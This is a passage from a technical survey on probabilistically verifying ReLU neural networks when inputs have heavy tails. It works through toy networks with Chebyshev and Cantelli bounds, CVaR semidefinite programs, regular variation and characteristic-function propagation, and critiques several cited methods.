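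A similar bound holds for GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. The two functions never differ by more than about 0.17, so if C is computed in the maximum norm, we only need to replace Cₖ₋₁ with Cₖ₋₁ + 0.17 from the second layer on. A GELU network therefore also stays within a constant of the bias-free ReLU network. This explains why the GELU network tested in *Exactness at Inference* (2026) diverged on both sides, a result the paper describes as contrary to intuition. A single GELU neuron grows on one side and flattens out on the other, but the bias-free ReLU network has a separate slope in each direction, and both slopes can be nonzero.

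### The tails of f and g

The hidden layer of f has weight 1 and bias −1, so C₁ = 1. The output layer has weight −1 and bias 3, which gives C = 1·1 + 3 = 4. The bias-free network is f₀(x) = −ReLU(x).

Suppose the input is standard Cauchy and a verifier truncates it to [-10, 10]. Within that interval, f violates its requirement for inputs between 4 and 10, which have probability 0.046. Inputs outside the interval have probability 0.063, so truncation alone bounds the violation probability between 0.046 and 0.110.

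On the right, f₀(1) = −1, which is below −4/10. Every input above 10 is therefore a violation, and the lower bound rises to 0.078. On the left, f₀(−1) = 0 and the test is inconclusive at every radius. But f equals 3 throughout the left tail, so no violations occur there.

| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation to [−10, 10] | 0.046 | 0.110 |
| Right tail settled by C = 4 | 0.078 | 0.110 |
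| Left tail evaluated directly | 0.078 | 0.078 |

The test fails completely for g because removing the biases leaves ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) = 0, which never exceeds C/r in size. The output of g in its tails comes entirely from the biases, so a better value of C would not help.

Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would give two classes identical slopes unless its output is constant. They did not measure how often this happens. A small network can easily produce constant output, since it is enough for all the neurons in one layer to be off, as on the left side of f.

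### Checking every direction

With one input there are only two directions to check, but with several there are infinitely many. Because f₀ scales with its input, the verifier can cover them all by checking the surface of the box [−1, 1]ⁿ. This surface has 2n faces, and ordinary bound propagation works on each because it is bounded. If it proves that f₀ is at least m > 0 on every face, then f meets its requirement at every input with a coordinate larger than C/m in absolute value. The tail then contains no violations, so the verifier can leave δ out of its upper bound on the violation probability.

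If f₀ is positive on some parts of the surface and negative on others, the verifier can split the faces. Each piece then represents an infinite cone of inputs. The probability of a cone is harder to compute than that of a box, as is also true of the regions that neuron splitting produces.

Sampling directions is easier but can miss exceptions. Ebrahim and colleagues built a network that scores how badly a medical risk model fits its data. They use the sign of the network's bias-free output to determine whether the test will detect a given kind of misfit once there are enough patients. The bias-free output was positive in all 250,000 random directions sampled in 36 dimensions, but an optimization search found a direction with a checkerboard pattern of alternating signs where the output was −0.281.

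The random sample shows, with 95% confidence, that such directions make up less than 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. This bound would be useful information about the tail of an input distribution that favours no direction. Other distributions can concentrate their large values in a few directions that a uniform sample may miss.

### Linear programming on infinite regions

Linear programming finds the minimum or maximum of a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and it does not require the set of allowed points to be bounded. If a linear region is the set Ax ≤ b and the network equals v·x + a there, a linear program for its minimum has three possible outcomes:

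- The region is empty, so no input produces this on/off pattern.
- The minimum is finite.
- The output falls without limit. The solver can then supply a direction d with Ad ≤ 0 and v·d < 0. Moving along d never leaves the region, and the output keeps falling.

A second program finds the maximum. Together they settle every region of f and g.

| Network and region | Output | Minimum | Maximum | Violations |
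|---|---|---|---|---|
| f on (−∞, 1] | 3 | 3 | 3 | none |
| f on [1, ∞) | 4 − x | −∞ | 3 | x > 4 |
| g on (−∞, 0] | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | all |
| g on [0, 1] | x − 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | x < 0.5 |
| g on [1, ∞) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

A region where v·x + a takes both signs needs no further splitting, because the inequality v·x + a < 0 selects exactly the violating part. The violation probability is the sum of the probabilities of these parts. For a network with one input, this gives the exact answer under all three distributions. With many inputs, the number of regions can be very large, and their probabilities are again hard to compute. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) derives exact expressions for the probability that a random input falls on each affine piece.

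Several verifiers already examine fixed on/off patterns, but only on restricted input domains. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses linear programming to discard impossible patterns within a given domain. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes an algorithm for full verification on a bounded domain, which moves from region to region and checks the affine function on each. *Hyperlyve* (2026) presents a tool that tests every region in a chosen domain exactly to prove that a dynamical system is stable there. In *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019), the regions cover the whole input space, but the verifier still assumes that the input lies in a box.

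The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives two other reasons why most research uses boxes: efficient methods exist for computing valid bounds on each variable, and boxes simplify the analysis of complicated formulations.

### Why mixed-integer encodings need finite bounds

Mixed-integer programming handles all the on/off patterns in one optimization problem. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) calls this formulation the root of many verification algorithms. A common version describes a neuron with pre-activation z and output y by a binary variable s, which is 1 if the neuron is on, and a large constant M:

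y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ Ms, y ≤ z + M(1 − s).

If s = 1, these inequalities force y = z, and if s = 0 they force y = 0. The encoding is correct only if z always lies between −M and M. If z falls outside that range, no choice of y and s satisfies all four inequalities, so the solver's search excludes the inputs that produce it.

With M = 3, the encoding of f excludes every input below −2 or above 4. The smallest remaining output is f(4) = 0, so the solver would report that f never violates its requirement. A larger M allows a wider range of inputs, but no finite M covers the whole real line. Solvers can avoid M by branching on s and adding the exact linear constraints for each state.

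Scaling is another way to obtain a valid M. Hertrich and colleagues used a mixed-integer program to study which functions a bias-free network can compute. Rescaling the network did not affect their question, so they restricted its coefficients to [−1, 1]. No pre-activation could then exceed 14 in absolute value, so they used 15 in place of infinity. Similarly, a verifier can apply a mixed-integer program to f₀ on the faces of the unit box, where all pre-activations are bounded, and use C to transfer the result to the tail of f.

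### Regular variation and the angular measure

The probability of a violation among very large inputs depends on the directions those inputs take. Extreme value theory describes this with regular variation. Lafon, Naveau and Fablet (2023), in *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes*, define a random variable as regularly varying with tail index α > 0 if

P(X > tx | X > t) → x^(−α) as t → ∞.

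The Cauchy has index 1 and the scaled t has index 3. The normal and the log-normal are not regularly varying, although the log-normal is heavy-tailed.

A random vector X is regularly varying if its length ‖X‖ is regularly varying and the distribution of its direction X/‖X‖, given ‖X‖ > r, converges to a fixed distribution S as r grows. S is called the angular measure. Lafon and colleagues state this definition for vectors with non-negative coordinates, but it extends to coordinates of either sign if S is a distribution on the whole sphere.

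Two standard Cauchy inputs can have very different angular measures, depending on their joint distribution. If they are independent, a long input vector almost always has one very large coordinate and one ordinary coordinate, so the angular measure puts probability 1/4 on each of the four axis directions. In the bivariate Cauchy distribution, where both inputs share one random scale, the direction is uniform on the circle.

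For a ReLU network f,

P(f(X) < 0 | ‖X‖ > r) → S(directions u with f₀(u) < 0),

provided that X is regularly varying and S gives probability zero to the directions with f₀(u) = 0. The proof uses the sign test. At radius r, the test leaves undecided only the directions in which |f₀(u)| ≤ C/r, and as r grows this set shrinks to the directions where f₀ is zero. A lemma of Lafon and colleagues reflects the same fact, since it shows that adding a fixed bias to a regularly varying vector does not change its limiting behaviour.

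Network g shows why the condition on f₀(u) = 0 matters. Its bias-free output is never negative, so the formula gives 0. But with a Cauchy input, half of the inputs with large magnitude are negative and violate the requirement, so the true limit is 1/2.

For independent heavy-tailed inputs with the same distribution, the limit is easy to compute because it depends on f₀ only along the axes. Lafon and colleagues prove that the output of a ReLU network with n such inputs has an angular measure concentrated on at most n directions. This count assumes that only positive values are extreme; with symmetric inputs such as the Cauchy, it can be 2n. Lafon and colleagues regard the result as a serious limitation for generating realistic extremes, such as simultaneous floods at several points on a river. For verification, it means that 2n evaluations of f₀ are enough to compute the limit if none of them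 is zero.

### Why the limit is not a bound

The limit does not say how close the probability is at a particular r. Consider a network with two inputs:

q(x₁, x₂) = 3ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 2x₁ + x₂.

The network violates the requirement q ≥ 0 exactly when both inputs are positive and each is less than twice the other. It has no biases, so C = 0 and q always has the same sign as its bias-free version. Any error in the limit therefore comes from the input distribution. The table gives the probability of a violation among inputs whose Euclidean distance from the origin is greater than r.

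| r | Independent Cauchy inputs | Bivariate Cauchy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 10.2% |
| Limit | 0 | 10.2% |

Under the bivariate Cauchy, direction and length are independent, so the limit is exact at every radius. With independent inputs, the limit is 0 but the probability is positive at every finite radius. A verifier that used the limit beyond r = 10 would miss violations with a total probability of 0.0015. To be sound, it must either use a proven bound on the error at that radius or compute the probabilities of the violating cones under the actual distribution. The angular measure can still help choose where to draw importance samples.

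If the input distribution comes from data, the tail index and the angular measure are estimates. Lafon and colleagues fitted the tail of a simulated variable whose true index was 1.5, and got 1.28 from the largest 20% of the observations and 1.67 from the largest 10%. With an index of 1.28, 5.2% of the values above a high threshold would be more than ten times the threshold. With 1.67, the share would be 2.1%, and with the true index it is 3.2%.

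They also describe a statistical test for choosing the radius beyond which length and direction look independent. Passing the test means only that the sample showed no clear dependence. It does not bound the error in the violation probability. The approximation should be best for the largest inputs, but the sample contains the fewest of these to check it against.

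## Guarantees from the mean and covariance alone

A verifier can avoid estimating a tail index and an angular measure by proving a bound that holds for every input distribution with a given mean and covariance. Such a bound needs no box, and it covers heavy tails as long as the variance is finite. But it must also hold for distributions far worse than the actual one, so it is usually loose.

### The one-sided bound for f and g

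The one-sided Chebyshev inequality, also known as Cantelli's inequality, applies to any variable with mean μ and variance σ². For γ > μ,

P(X ≥ γ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (γ − μ)²).

Network f violates its requirement when its input X exceeds 4. If X has mean 0 and variance 1, the violation probability is at most 1/17, or about 0.059, by Cantelli's inequality.

The proof needs only one quadratic function, ((4x + 1)/17)². This function is never negative and is at least 1 for every x ≥ 4, so its expected value is an upper bound on P(X ≥ 4). This value is (16·E[X²] + 8·E[X] + 1)/289 = 17/289 = 1/17. In functional Lagrangian duality, the function is a quadratic multiplier that is valid on the whole real line.

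No better bound is possible from the same information. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (Rujeerapaiboon, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2016) gives the two-point distribution that attains it. X equals 4 with probability 1/17 and −1/4 with probability 16/17, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. Since f(4) = 0 still meets the requirement, the upper point must be slightly above 4 to cause a violation, and moving it closer to 4 brings the violation probability as close to 1/17 as we like.

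The true values are 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ for the normal and 3.1 × 10⁻³ for the scaled t. The bound is nearly 1,900 times the true value for the normal but only 19 times the true value for the scaled t.

For g, the inequality shows that the probability of meeting the requirement, P(X ≥ 0.5), is at most 0.8. The violation probability of g is therefore between 0.2 and 1, and both bounds are attainable. For example, an input that takes only the values 0.4 and −2.5 can have mean 0 and variance 1, and it always violates the requirement.

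The mean and covariance also don't specify whether variables are independent. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues point out that the sum of many independent, identically distributed variables is approximately normal, while a sum of merely uncorrelated ones can follow any distribution with the same mean and variance. If the input to f were an average of 100 independent sensor readings, rescaled to variance 1, the true violation probability would usually be much closer to the value for a normal input, but the bound would still be 1/17.

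### Confidence ellipsoids

For a network with n inputs, Fazlyab and colleagues start from an ellipsoid that contains the input with probability at least p:

(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ k.

The square root of the left side is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far x is from the mean in standard deviations. For a Gaussian input, k is the p-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom. For any other distribution with the same mean and covariance, k = n/(1 − p) is large enough. *A simple proof for the multivariate Chebyshev inequality* (2013) derives this from Markov's inequality. The squared distance has expected value n, so it exceeds n/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p.

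| Inputs | Remainder 1 − p | Gaussian radius | Chebyshev radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 2.45 | 6.32 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 11.2 | 44.7 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.42 | 316 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 13.1 | 3,160 |

If the 100 inputs were independent scaled t variables, a radius of about 160 would be enough for a remainder of 10⁻⁵. The Chebyshev radius is 20 times larger because it also covers an input vector that equals its mean except once in 100,000 draws, when it lies 3,160 standard deviations away in a random direction.

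If the network is safe on the whole ellipsoid, the requirement holds with probability at least p under the original distribution, because Fazlyab and colleagues count every input outside the ellipsoid as a possible violation.

An ellipsoid bound covers violations in every direction, so it is looser than necessary if they all lie on one side. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues cite a sharper bound for convex violation sets. If such a set is at Mahalanobis distance d from the mean, its probability is at most 1/(1 + d²), regardless of the number of inputs. At a distance of 3,160, this bound is about 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the ellipsoid bound for 100 inputs.

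The violation set of a ReLU network is usually not convex, but it has at most one convex piece in each linear region. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues also cite an efficient algorithm for computing the best possible bound for a union of convex pieces, but using it here would require a list of the pieces. Restricting the support makes the problem harder. If all inputs are known to be non-negative, computing the best bound is NP-hard even for a single convex polyhedron.

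### Quadratic constraints for the ReLU

The next step is to prove that the network is safe on the ellipsoid. Fazlyab and colleagues describe a ReLU neuron with pre-activation z and output y by three conditions:

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y² = zy.

Together, these constraints are equivalent to y = ReLU(z) for every real z, so they need no limits l and u. The quadratic equation replaces the upper line of the linear relaxation.

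Another constraint connects any two neurons i and j:

(yⱼ − yᵢ)² ≤ (yⱼ − yᵢ)(zⱼ − zᵢ).

The constraint holds because ReLU never decreases and its slope never exceeds 1. In g, the two pre-activations, x and x − 1, always differ by 1, so the constraint gives d² ≤ d for the difference d = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Hence d lies between 0 and 1, and g lies between −0.5 and 0.5 on the entire real line, which is its exact range. Linear bounds on [−R, R] gave only −R/2 to R/2.

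The verifier adds these constraints together with adjustable weights and looks for a combination that proves the requirement. For f, write y for ReLU(x − 1), so that the output is 3 − y. On the interval [−4, 4], the following identity is a complete proof:

3 − y = (16 − x²)/8 + (y − x + 1)/2 − y(y − x + 1)/2 + (x − 2y + 2)²/8.

The first term on the right is non-negative because x² ≤ 16, and the second because y ≥ x − 1. The third is zero because y² = (x − 1)y, and the last is a square. So f is at least 0 on the interval.

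Semidefinite programming can find the weights. It is a type of convex optimization whose constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues, which makes a quadratic function non-negative everywhere. Fazlyab and colleagues use semidefinite programming to find the smallest ellipsoid that they can prove, from the constraints, contains the network's output. For a deep network, they repeat the computation layer by layer if no layer is wider than the one before it and the weight matrices have full rank. Otherwise they treat all the layers in one larger program. The confidence level stays at p throughout, because each ellipsoid contains every point that can arise from the previous one.

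With n = 1, the interval [−4, 4] is the Chebyshev ellipsoid for 1 − p = 1/16. The method therefore bounds the violation probability of f by 1/16, slightly worse than Cantelli's 1/17 because the interval also excludes harmless inputs below −4. The method proves nothing about g because every interval around the mean contains x = 0, which violates the requirement. An interval short enough to contain only violations has a half-width below 0.5, and Chebyshev's inequality gives no positive lower bound on its probability.

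The paper's numerical experiment used only Gaussian inputs. Fazlyab and colleagues took networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons with random weights, and plotted the 95% output ellipsoid against 10,000 samples. They did not test the Chebyshev ellipsoid, which would have had a radius of 6.32 instead of 2.45.

### Conditional value-at-risk

A bound on the violation probability doesn't limit how bad the violations are. Kishida therefore uses conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. At risk level ε, it is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. For a loss L,

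CVaR_ε(L) = min over β of β + E[max(L − β, 0)]/ε.

For a continuous distribution, the best β is the value that L exceeds with probability ε. If the CVaR is at most 0, L is positive with probability at most ε, and the negative losses in the tail offset any positive ones.

The natural loss for f is −f(X). The table gives the average output of f in its worst cases, which is the CVaR of this loss with its sign reversed.

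| Input | Worst 1/17 of cases | Worst 1/1,000 of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 2.01 | 0.63 |
| Scaled t | 1.90 | −4.90 |
| Worst distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 | 0 | −27.6 |
| Standard Cauchy | −∞ | −∞ |

The normal and the scaled t are almost the same at level 1/17, and their tails differ noticeably only at the smaller level.

The worst-case CVaR is the largest CVaR over all distributions with mean μ and covariance Σ. Computing it looks difficult because there are infinitely many of them, but for a quadratic loss xᵀΠx + 2θᵀx + ρ it equals the solution of a semidefinite program:

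minimize β + Tr(ΩN)/ε
subject to N ⪰ 0 and N − [Π, θ; θᵀ, ρ − β] ⪰ 0.

Here ⪰ 0 means that a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, the semicolon separates the rows of a block matrix, and Ω is the matrix of second moments of the vector (x, 1). The matrix N defines a quadratic function that lies above both 0 and L − β. The function's expected value is Tr(ΩN), which depends only on the mean and covariance. The proof of Cantelli's bound uses the same method, with a quadratic function that lies above the indicator of a violation.

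### From the input to the output of the network

Kishida's main theorem carries a CVaR condition through the network. Its semidefinite condition has the form

M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0,

where P describes the input, Q combines the ReLU constraints and S describes the requirement. If the condition holds, the quadratic function for the output is never larger than the one for the input. A larger loss cannot have a smaller CVaR, so if the input function has a worst-case CVaR of at most 0, so does the output function.

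The comparison between the two functions holds for every real input because the quadratic function grows fast enough to cover the tail. It therefore needs no later correction for inputs outside an ellipsoid.

For f, the loss −f(x) never exceeds (x² − 16)/8, as the identity above shows. The worst-case CVaR of this function is (1/ε − 16)/8, which is at most 0 when ε is at least 1/16. A quadratic centred away from the mean does better. The function

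(2/17)(x + 1/4)² − 17/8

also lies above −f(x) everywhere, and the ReLU constraints are strong enough to prove it. Its worst-case CVaR at level 1/17 is exactly 0. The method therefore recovers Cantelli's bound and proves something more: the average output in the worst 1/17 of cases is never negative.

The off-centre function matters because, by a lemma in Kishida's paper, the CVaR and confidence methods give the same set when ε = 1 − p and the input set is an ellipsoid around the mean, shaped by Σ, with only its size left to choose. For mean 0, the worst-case CVaR of xᵀΣ⁻¹x is n/ε, and the Chebyshev ellipsoid limits the same quantity to n/(1 − p).

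The same distribution is the worst case for both methods. It puts probability ε on the surface of the ellipsoid and the rest at the centre. All the inputs in its tail are equally far from the centre, so their average distance equals the smallest distance, and measuring severity adds nothing. Any advantage of the CVaR method must come from other input shapes, such as polytopes.

Kishida's first experiment confirms the lemma for a small control system with two state variables, each with variance 1/4. At ε = 0.1, the input set is a disc of radius √5. The guarantee allows up to 10% of inputs to fall outside this disc, but a normally distributed input falls outside with probability 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. Some samples from a t distribution fall outside the plotted sets, as the guarantee permits.

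### The digits experiment

The second experiment is one of the few in this literature to test a network on heavy-tailed inputs. Kishida trained a classifier on the Digits dataset, which contains 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. The network has 64 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and it classifies 98% of the test images correctly.

Kishida then generated inputs from six families of distributions, all with the mean and covariance of the images of the digit 6. An input's margin is the score of class 6 minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means the network classified the input correctly. The last column shows the average margin over the worst 20% of inputs.

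| Distribution | Share correctly classified | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Tail average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.000 | 8.105 | 1.135 | 6.450 |
| Normal | 1.000 | 7.116 | 1.927 | 4.280 |
| Power law | 0.973 | 7.637 | 2.797 | 3.941 |
| Log-normal | 0.986 | 7.424 | 2.379 | 3.869 |
| Weibull | 0.985 | 7.324 | 2.266 | 3.834 |
| Student t | 0.943 | 5.841 | 4.344 | −0.092 |

The classifier made no errors on the normal inputs but misclassified 5.7% of the t inputs, although the two have the same mean and covariance. Testing it only with Gaussian noise would not have revealed these errors.

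The tail average of −0.092 does not contradict the certificate, which covers every distribution with this mean and covariance at ε = 0.2. This is because the paper's requirement limits the CVaR for each rival class separately, while the margin in the table uses whichever rival scores highest on each input.

The separate conditions for classes 8 and 0 can both hold even when the joint condition fails. Suppose that in 10% of cases class 8 beats class 6 by 1 point and class 0 trails class 6 by 10, that in another 10% classes 8 and 0 swap roles, and that in the remaining 80% both trail class 6 by 5. The joint margin in the worst 20% of cases is −1, so the joint condition fails. For class 8 alone, the worst 20% consists of 10% in which it leads class 6 by 1 and 10% in which it trails by 5, so on average it trails by 2. The same is true of class 0, so both separate conditions hold.

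The semidefinite condition matches the table even less closely. As printed, the paper's separate conditions have the wrong sign and would require the correct class to lose. The matrix S then replaces the class differences with products of two differences. Such a product is positive whether class 6 beats both rivals or loses to both, so limiting these products doesn't guarantee a correct classification even after the sign is corrected.

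Kishida first found a matrix P for which the network condition holds and then checked whether P satisfies the condition on the input. The paper doesn't report the result of this check, so there may have been no certificate for the samples to contradict.

The negative figure suggests that a certificate for the joint margin at ε = 0.2 is impossible, since one distribution in the set already violates it. This is uncertain, because the paper doesn't give the number of samples or the degrees of freedom of the t distribution. With 1,000 samples, the tail average would come from 200 values and could easily be off by a few tenths.

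The size of the semidefinite program limits the method to small networks. Its matrix has one row for each input and hidden neuron, plus one more, for a total of 97 in the digits network. The pair constraints add one weight for each pair of neurons in a layer, or 496 weights for 32 neurons and over 500,000 for 1,024.

### When the covariance is missing or comes from data

A standard Cauchy input has no mean or variance, so neither method applies. This may go undetected when a program estimates the variance from samples, because the variance of a finite sample is always finite. For N standard Cauchy draws, the typical sample variance is about 1.4N, so it grows with the sample size instead of converging.

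Kishida recommends choosing ε based on the size of the dataset and the uncertainty in the mean and covariance. This matters a great deal for heavy tails, even when the variance exists, because a single outlier can distort the sample covariance by any amount, as *Fast and Robust* (2025) notes. An error in the variance changes the bound almost in proportion. If the true variance is 2 instead of 1, the correct bound for f is 2/18, or 0.111, instead of 0.059.

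When the data have heavy tails, the estimation error falls slowly as the sample grows. *Sub-Gaussian High-Dimensional Covariance Matrix Estimation under Elliptical Factor Model* (2024) reports the convergence rates of an earlier robust estimator. If the data have a finite fourth moment, its error shrinks like N^(−1/2), the same rate as for Gaussian data. If they have only a finite moment of order 2 + ε, where ε now stands for a number below 2, the rate slows to N^(−ε/(2+ε)). The scaled t has finite moments of every order below 3, so its rate is close to N^(−1/3). Reducing the error by a factor of 10 then takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times for the normal.

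Robust estimators reduce the influence of outliers. In the simulations of *User-Friendly Covariance Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2018), they clearly outperformed the sample covariance on heavy-tailed data and were almost as good on normal data. In *Improved covariance estimation*, Oliveira and Rico (2022) achieve the error rates of Gaussian data under a condition on moments of order 4 or higher, which the scaled t doesn't satisfy. *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio* (2026) describes distributions with fewer than four finite moments as harder, because the standard rate can fail for them.

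Another approach lets the mean and covariance vary within a confidence region. Delage and Ye introduced sets of this kind, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) reviews. However, the theorem that justifies the region assumes that the input lies within a fixed Mahalanobis distance R of its mean with probability 1, as *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014) states. The estimated region therefore relies on bounded support, which the Chebyshev bound itself does not need.

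Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, do not assume that the true mean and covariance are known. They compute the sample mean and covariance of N independent draws and bound the probability that the next draw falls outside an ellipsoid built from these estimates. As N grows, their bound approaches the usual n/λ² for an ellipsoid of radius λ in n dimensions.

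If we measure each of the N + 1 draws by its distance from their sample mean, scaled by their sample covariance, the squared distances always average n, so only a few draws can be far out. The new draw is equally likely to be any of the N + 1, so it is unlikely to be one of those few. The theorem is stated for distributions with a mean and covariance, but the proof doesn't require either to exist, so the result also holds for the Cauchy distribution.

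With n inputs and N draws, the bound can't fall below about n/N, so a remainder of 10⁻⁵ with 100 inputs takes about ten million draws. The bound's probability is also an average over all the datasets that could have been drawn, so an unlucky dataset can give an ellipsoid that leaves out more probability than the bound allows.

### Other moments and Wasserstein balls

Markov's inequality works with a moment of any order r > 0:

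P(|X| > 4) ≤ E|X|ʳ/4ʳ.

| Order of the moment | Standard normal | Scaled t | Standard Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.411 | 0.354 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | infinite |
| 4 | 0.0117 | infinite | infinite |
| Exact P(\|X\| > 4) | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0062 | 0.156 |

A moment of order 1/2 gives a valid but weak bound for f, even under the Cauchy input. Semidefinite programs can still compute bounds from higher moments. Rujeerapaiboon and colleagues note that these bounds are always tight for a single variable but generally loose for several.

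A Wasserstein ball specifies distributions by their distance from a chosen one instead of by their mean and covariance. A ball of radius θ contains every distribution within 1-Wasserstein distance θ of the chosen one. The 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.

Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, pass a Wasserstein ball of input distributions through a nonlinear function. They divide the input space into regions, replace each region with a single point that carries its probability, and evaluate the function at these points. This gives a discrete output distribution and a radius around it guaranteed to contain every output distribution the ball can produce. A region may extend to infinity because the error depends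 on the average distance to its point, not the largest. For the 1-Wasserstein distance, the input needs only a finite mean, which rules out the Cauchy distribution but not a t distribution with 1.5 degrees of freedom.

Moving probability m over a distance r contributes mr to the Wasserstein distance, so within a Wasserstein ball of radius θ, at most θ/r of the probability can move that far. The guarantee in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) includes a similar term, which depends on the ratio of the Wasserstein radius to the radius of the perturbations it already tolerates.

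For f, the worst distribution in the ball moves inputs from just below 4 to just above it. Around the standard normal, a radius of 0.01 raises the largest violation probability from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.008. This is well below Cantelli's 0.059, but the ball is too small to contain the scaled t, which is about 0.22 from the normal. A ball of radius 0.22 allows a violation probability of about 0.10, so the variance alone gives a better bound if the aim is to cover the scaled t.

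## Carrying the input distribution through the network

The mean and covariance leave out most of what a user may know about the noise. Given the full input distribution, a verifier can propagate it through the network layer by layer and compute any violation probability from the output distribution. This is difficult because neurons in the same layer share inputs, which makes their values dependent. A computer also has to represent each distribution with finitely many numbers, which is hardest in the tails.

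### Characteristic functions

The characteristic function of a random variable X is φ(t) = E[exp(itX)], where i is the imaginary unit and t is any real number. It determines the distribution completely. Because exp(itX) always lies on the unit circle, its average exists however large X can get. The three running inputs have simple characteristic functions:

- standard normal: exp(−t²/2)
- scaled t: (1 + |t|)·exp(−|t|)
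- standard Cauchy: exp(−|t|)

Heavy tails affect the characteristic function near t = 0, where its derivatives give the moments. The Cauchy distribution has no mean, so its characteristic function has a kink at 0. The characteristic function of the scaled t distribution has two derivatives at 0 but not a third.

In *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues carry these functions through a network. An affine step is easy, since aX + b has the characteristic function exp(itb)·φ(at), and a sum of independent variables has the product of their functions. For the ReLU they use the Hilbert transform H, an integral operator that multiplies exp(itx) by −i if x is positive and by i if x is negative. It therefore separates positive values from negative ones, and

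φ of ReLU(X) at t = ½[1 + φ(t)] + (i/2)[H(φ)(t) − H(φ)(0)].

For a fixed positive x, the right side equals exp(itx). For a negative x, it equals 1, the characteristic function of the constant 0. A similar formula turns the output's characteristic function back into probabilities.

These steps are all exact for network f because it has only one neuron. They give the correct violation probability of 0.078 for the Cauchy input without using a bounding box or moments.

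On a computer, the Hilbert transform becomes a sum over multiples of some step h, which reintroduces a form of truncation. The wave exp(ihx) is periodic in x, so the sum treats some distant values like near ones. The computed P(Y < y) may therefore count an output on the wrong side of y if it is more than π/h away from y. The resulting error is at most the probability of such outputs. For their Cauchy experiment, Pilipovsky and colleagues chose h = 0.05, which makes this distance 63. A standard Cauchy variable is further than 63 from the origin with probability 0.010, a scaled t variable with probability 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, and a normal variable practically never.

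The ReLU causes another numerical problem by mapping all negative values to 0, which creates a jump in its output distribution. Under the Cauchy input, ReLU(X − 1) is 0 with probability 0.75, so its characteristic function tends to 0.75 at large t. The paper chooses its range of t assuming that the function decays to 0, and it reports that errors at such jumps propagate from layer to layer.

### What independence between neurons costs

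Pilipovsky and colleagues add up the neurons of a layer by multiplying the neurons' characteristic functions. This is correct only if the neurons are independent, which they don't state. The two neurons of g both depend on the same x, but multiplying their characteristic functions gives the distribution of ReLU(X) − ReLU(X′ − 1) − 0.5, where X′ is an independent copy of X.

The error can go in either direction. Splitting the neuron of f into two identical halves leaves the function unchanged:

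f(x) = 3 − ½ReLU(x − 1) − ½ReLU(x − 1).

The product rule now averages two independent copies, which changes the violation probability.

| Network and input | Exact violation probability | Neurons treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| g, standard normal | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| g, scaled t | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| g, standard Cauchy | 0.648 | 0.695 |
| f split in two, standard normal | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
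| f split in two, scaled t | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| f split in two, standard Cauchy | 0.078 | 0.092 |

For the normal input, the rule underestimates the risk of f by a factor of about 4,100, because two independent copies are rarely both large. It overestimates the risk for the Cauchy input because averaging doesn't make Cauchy variables less extreme.

A joint characteristic function for the whole layer would avoid the error, but it has one variable per neuron. With 10,000 grid points per variable, a layer of ten neurons would need 10⁴⁰ points.

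Pilipovsky and colleagues tested 1,000 random networks with two Cauchy inputs and ten hidden neurons. For one of them, the method gave a 23.6% probability of a safe output, while sampling gave 27.9%. The researchers expect such differences to vanish as the numerical resolution improves, but a finer grid cannot remove the error from assuming independence. In a second test, with Gaussian inputs and five hidden layers of 50 neurons, the computed distributions were close to the sampled ones after 15 seconds. Random weights probably help because the correlations they create tend to cancel, but correlations need not cancel in a trained network.

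Stable distribution propagation, a method by Petersen and colleagues, also accepts Cauchy inputs. The normal and Cauchy families are both stable, meaning that a sum of independent members belongs to the same family after shifting and rescaling. The method replaces the network with a linear function around the centre of the input, so the output stays in the family. This is an approximation with no guarantee. Around x = 0, network f is constant at 3, so the method would find no violations under either input.

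### Upper and lower curves for the output distribution

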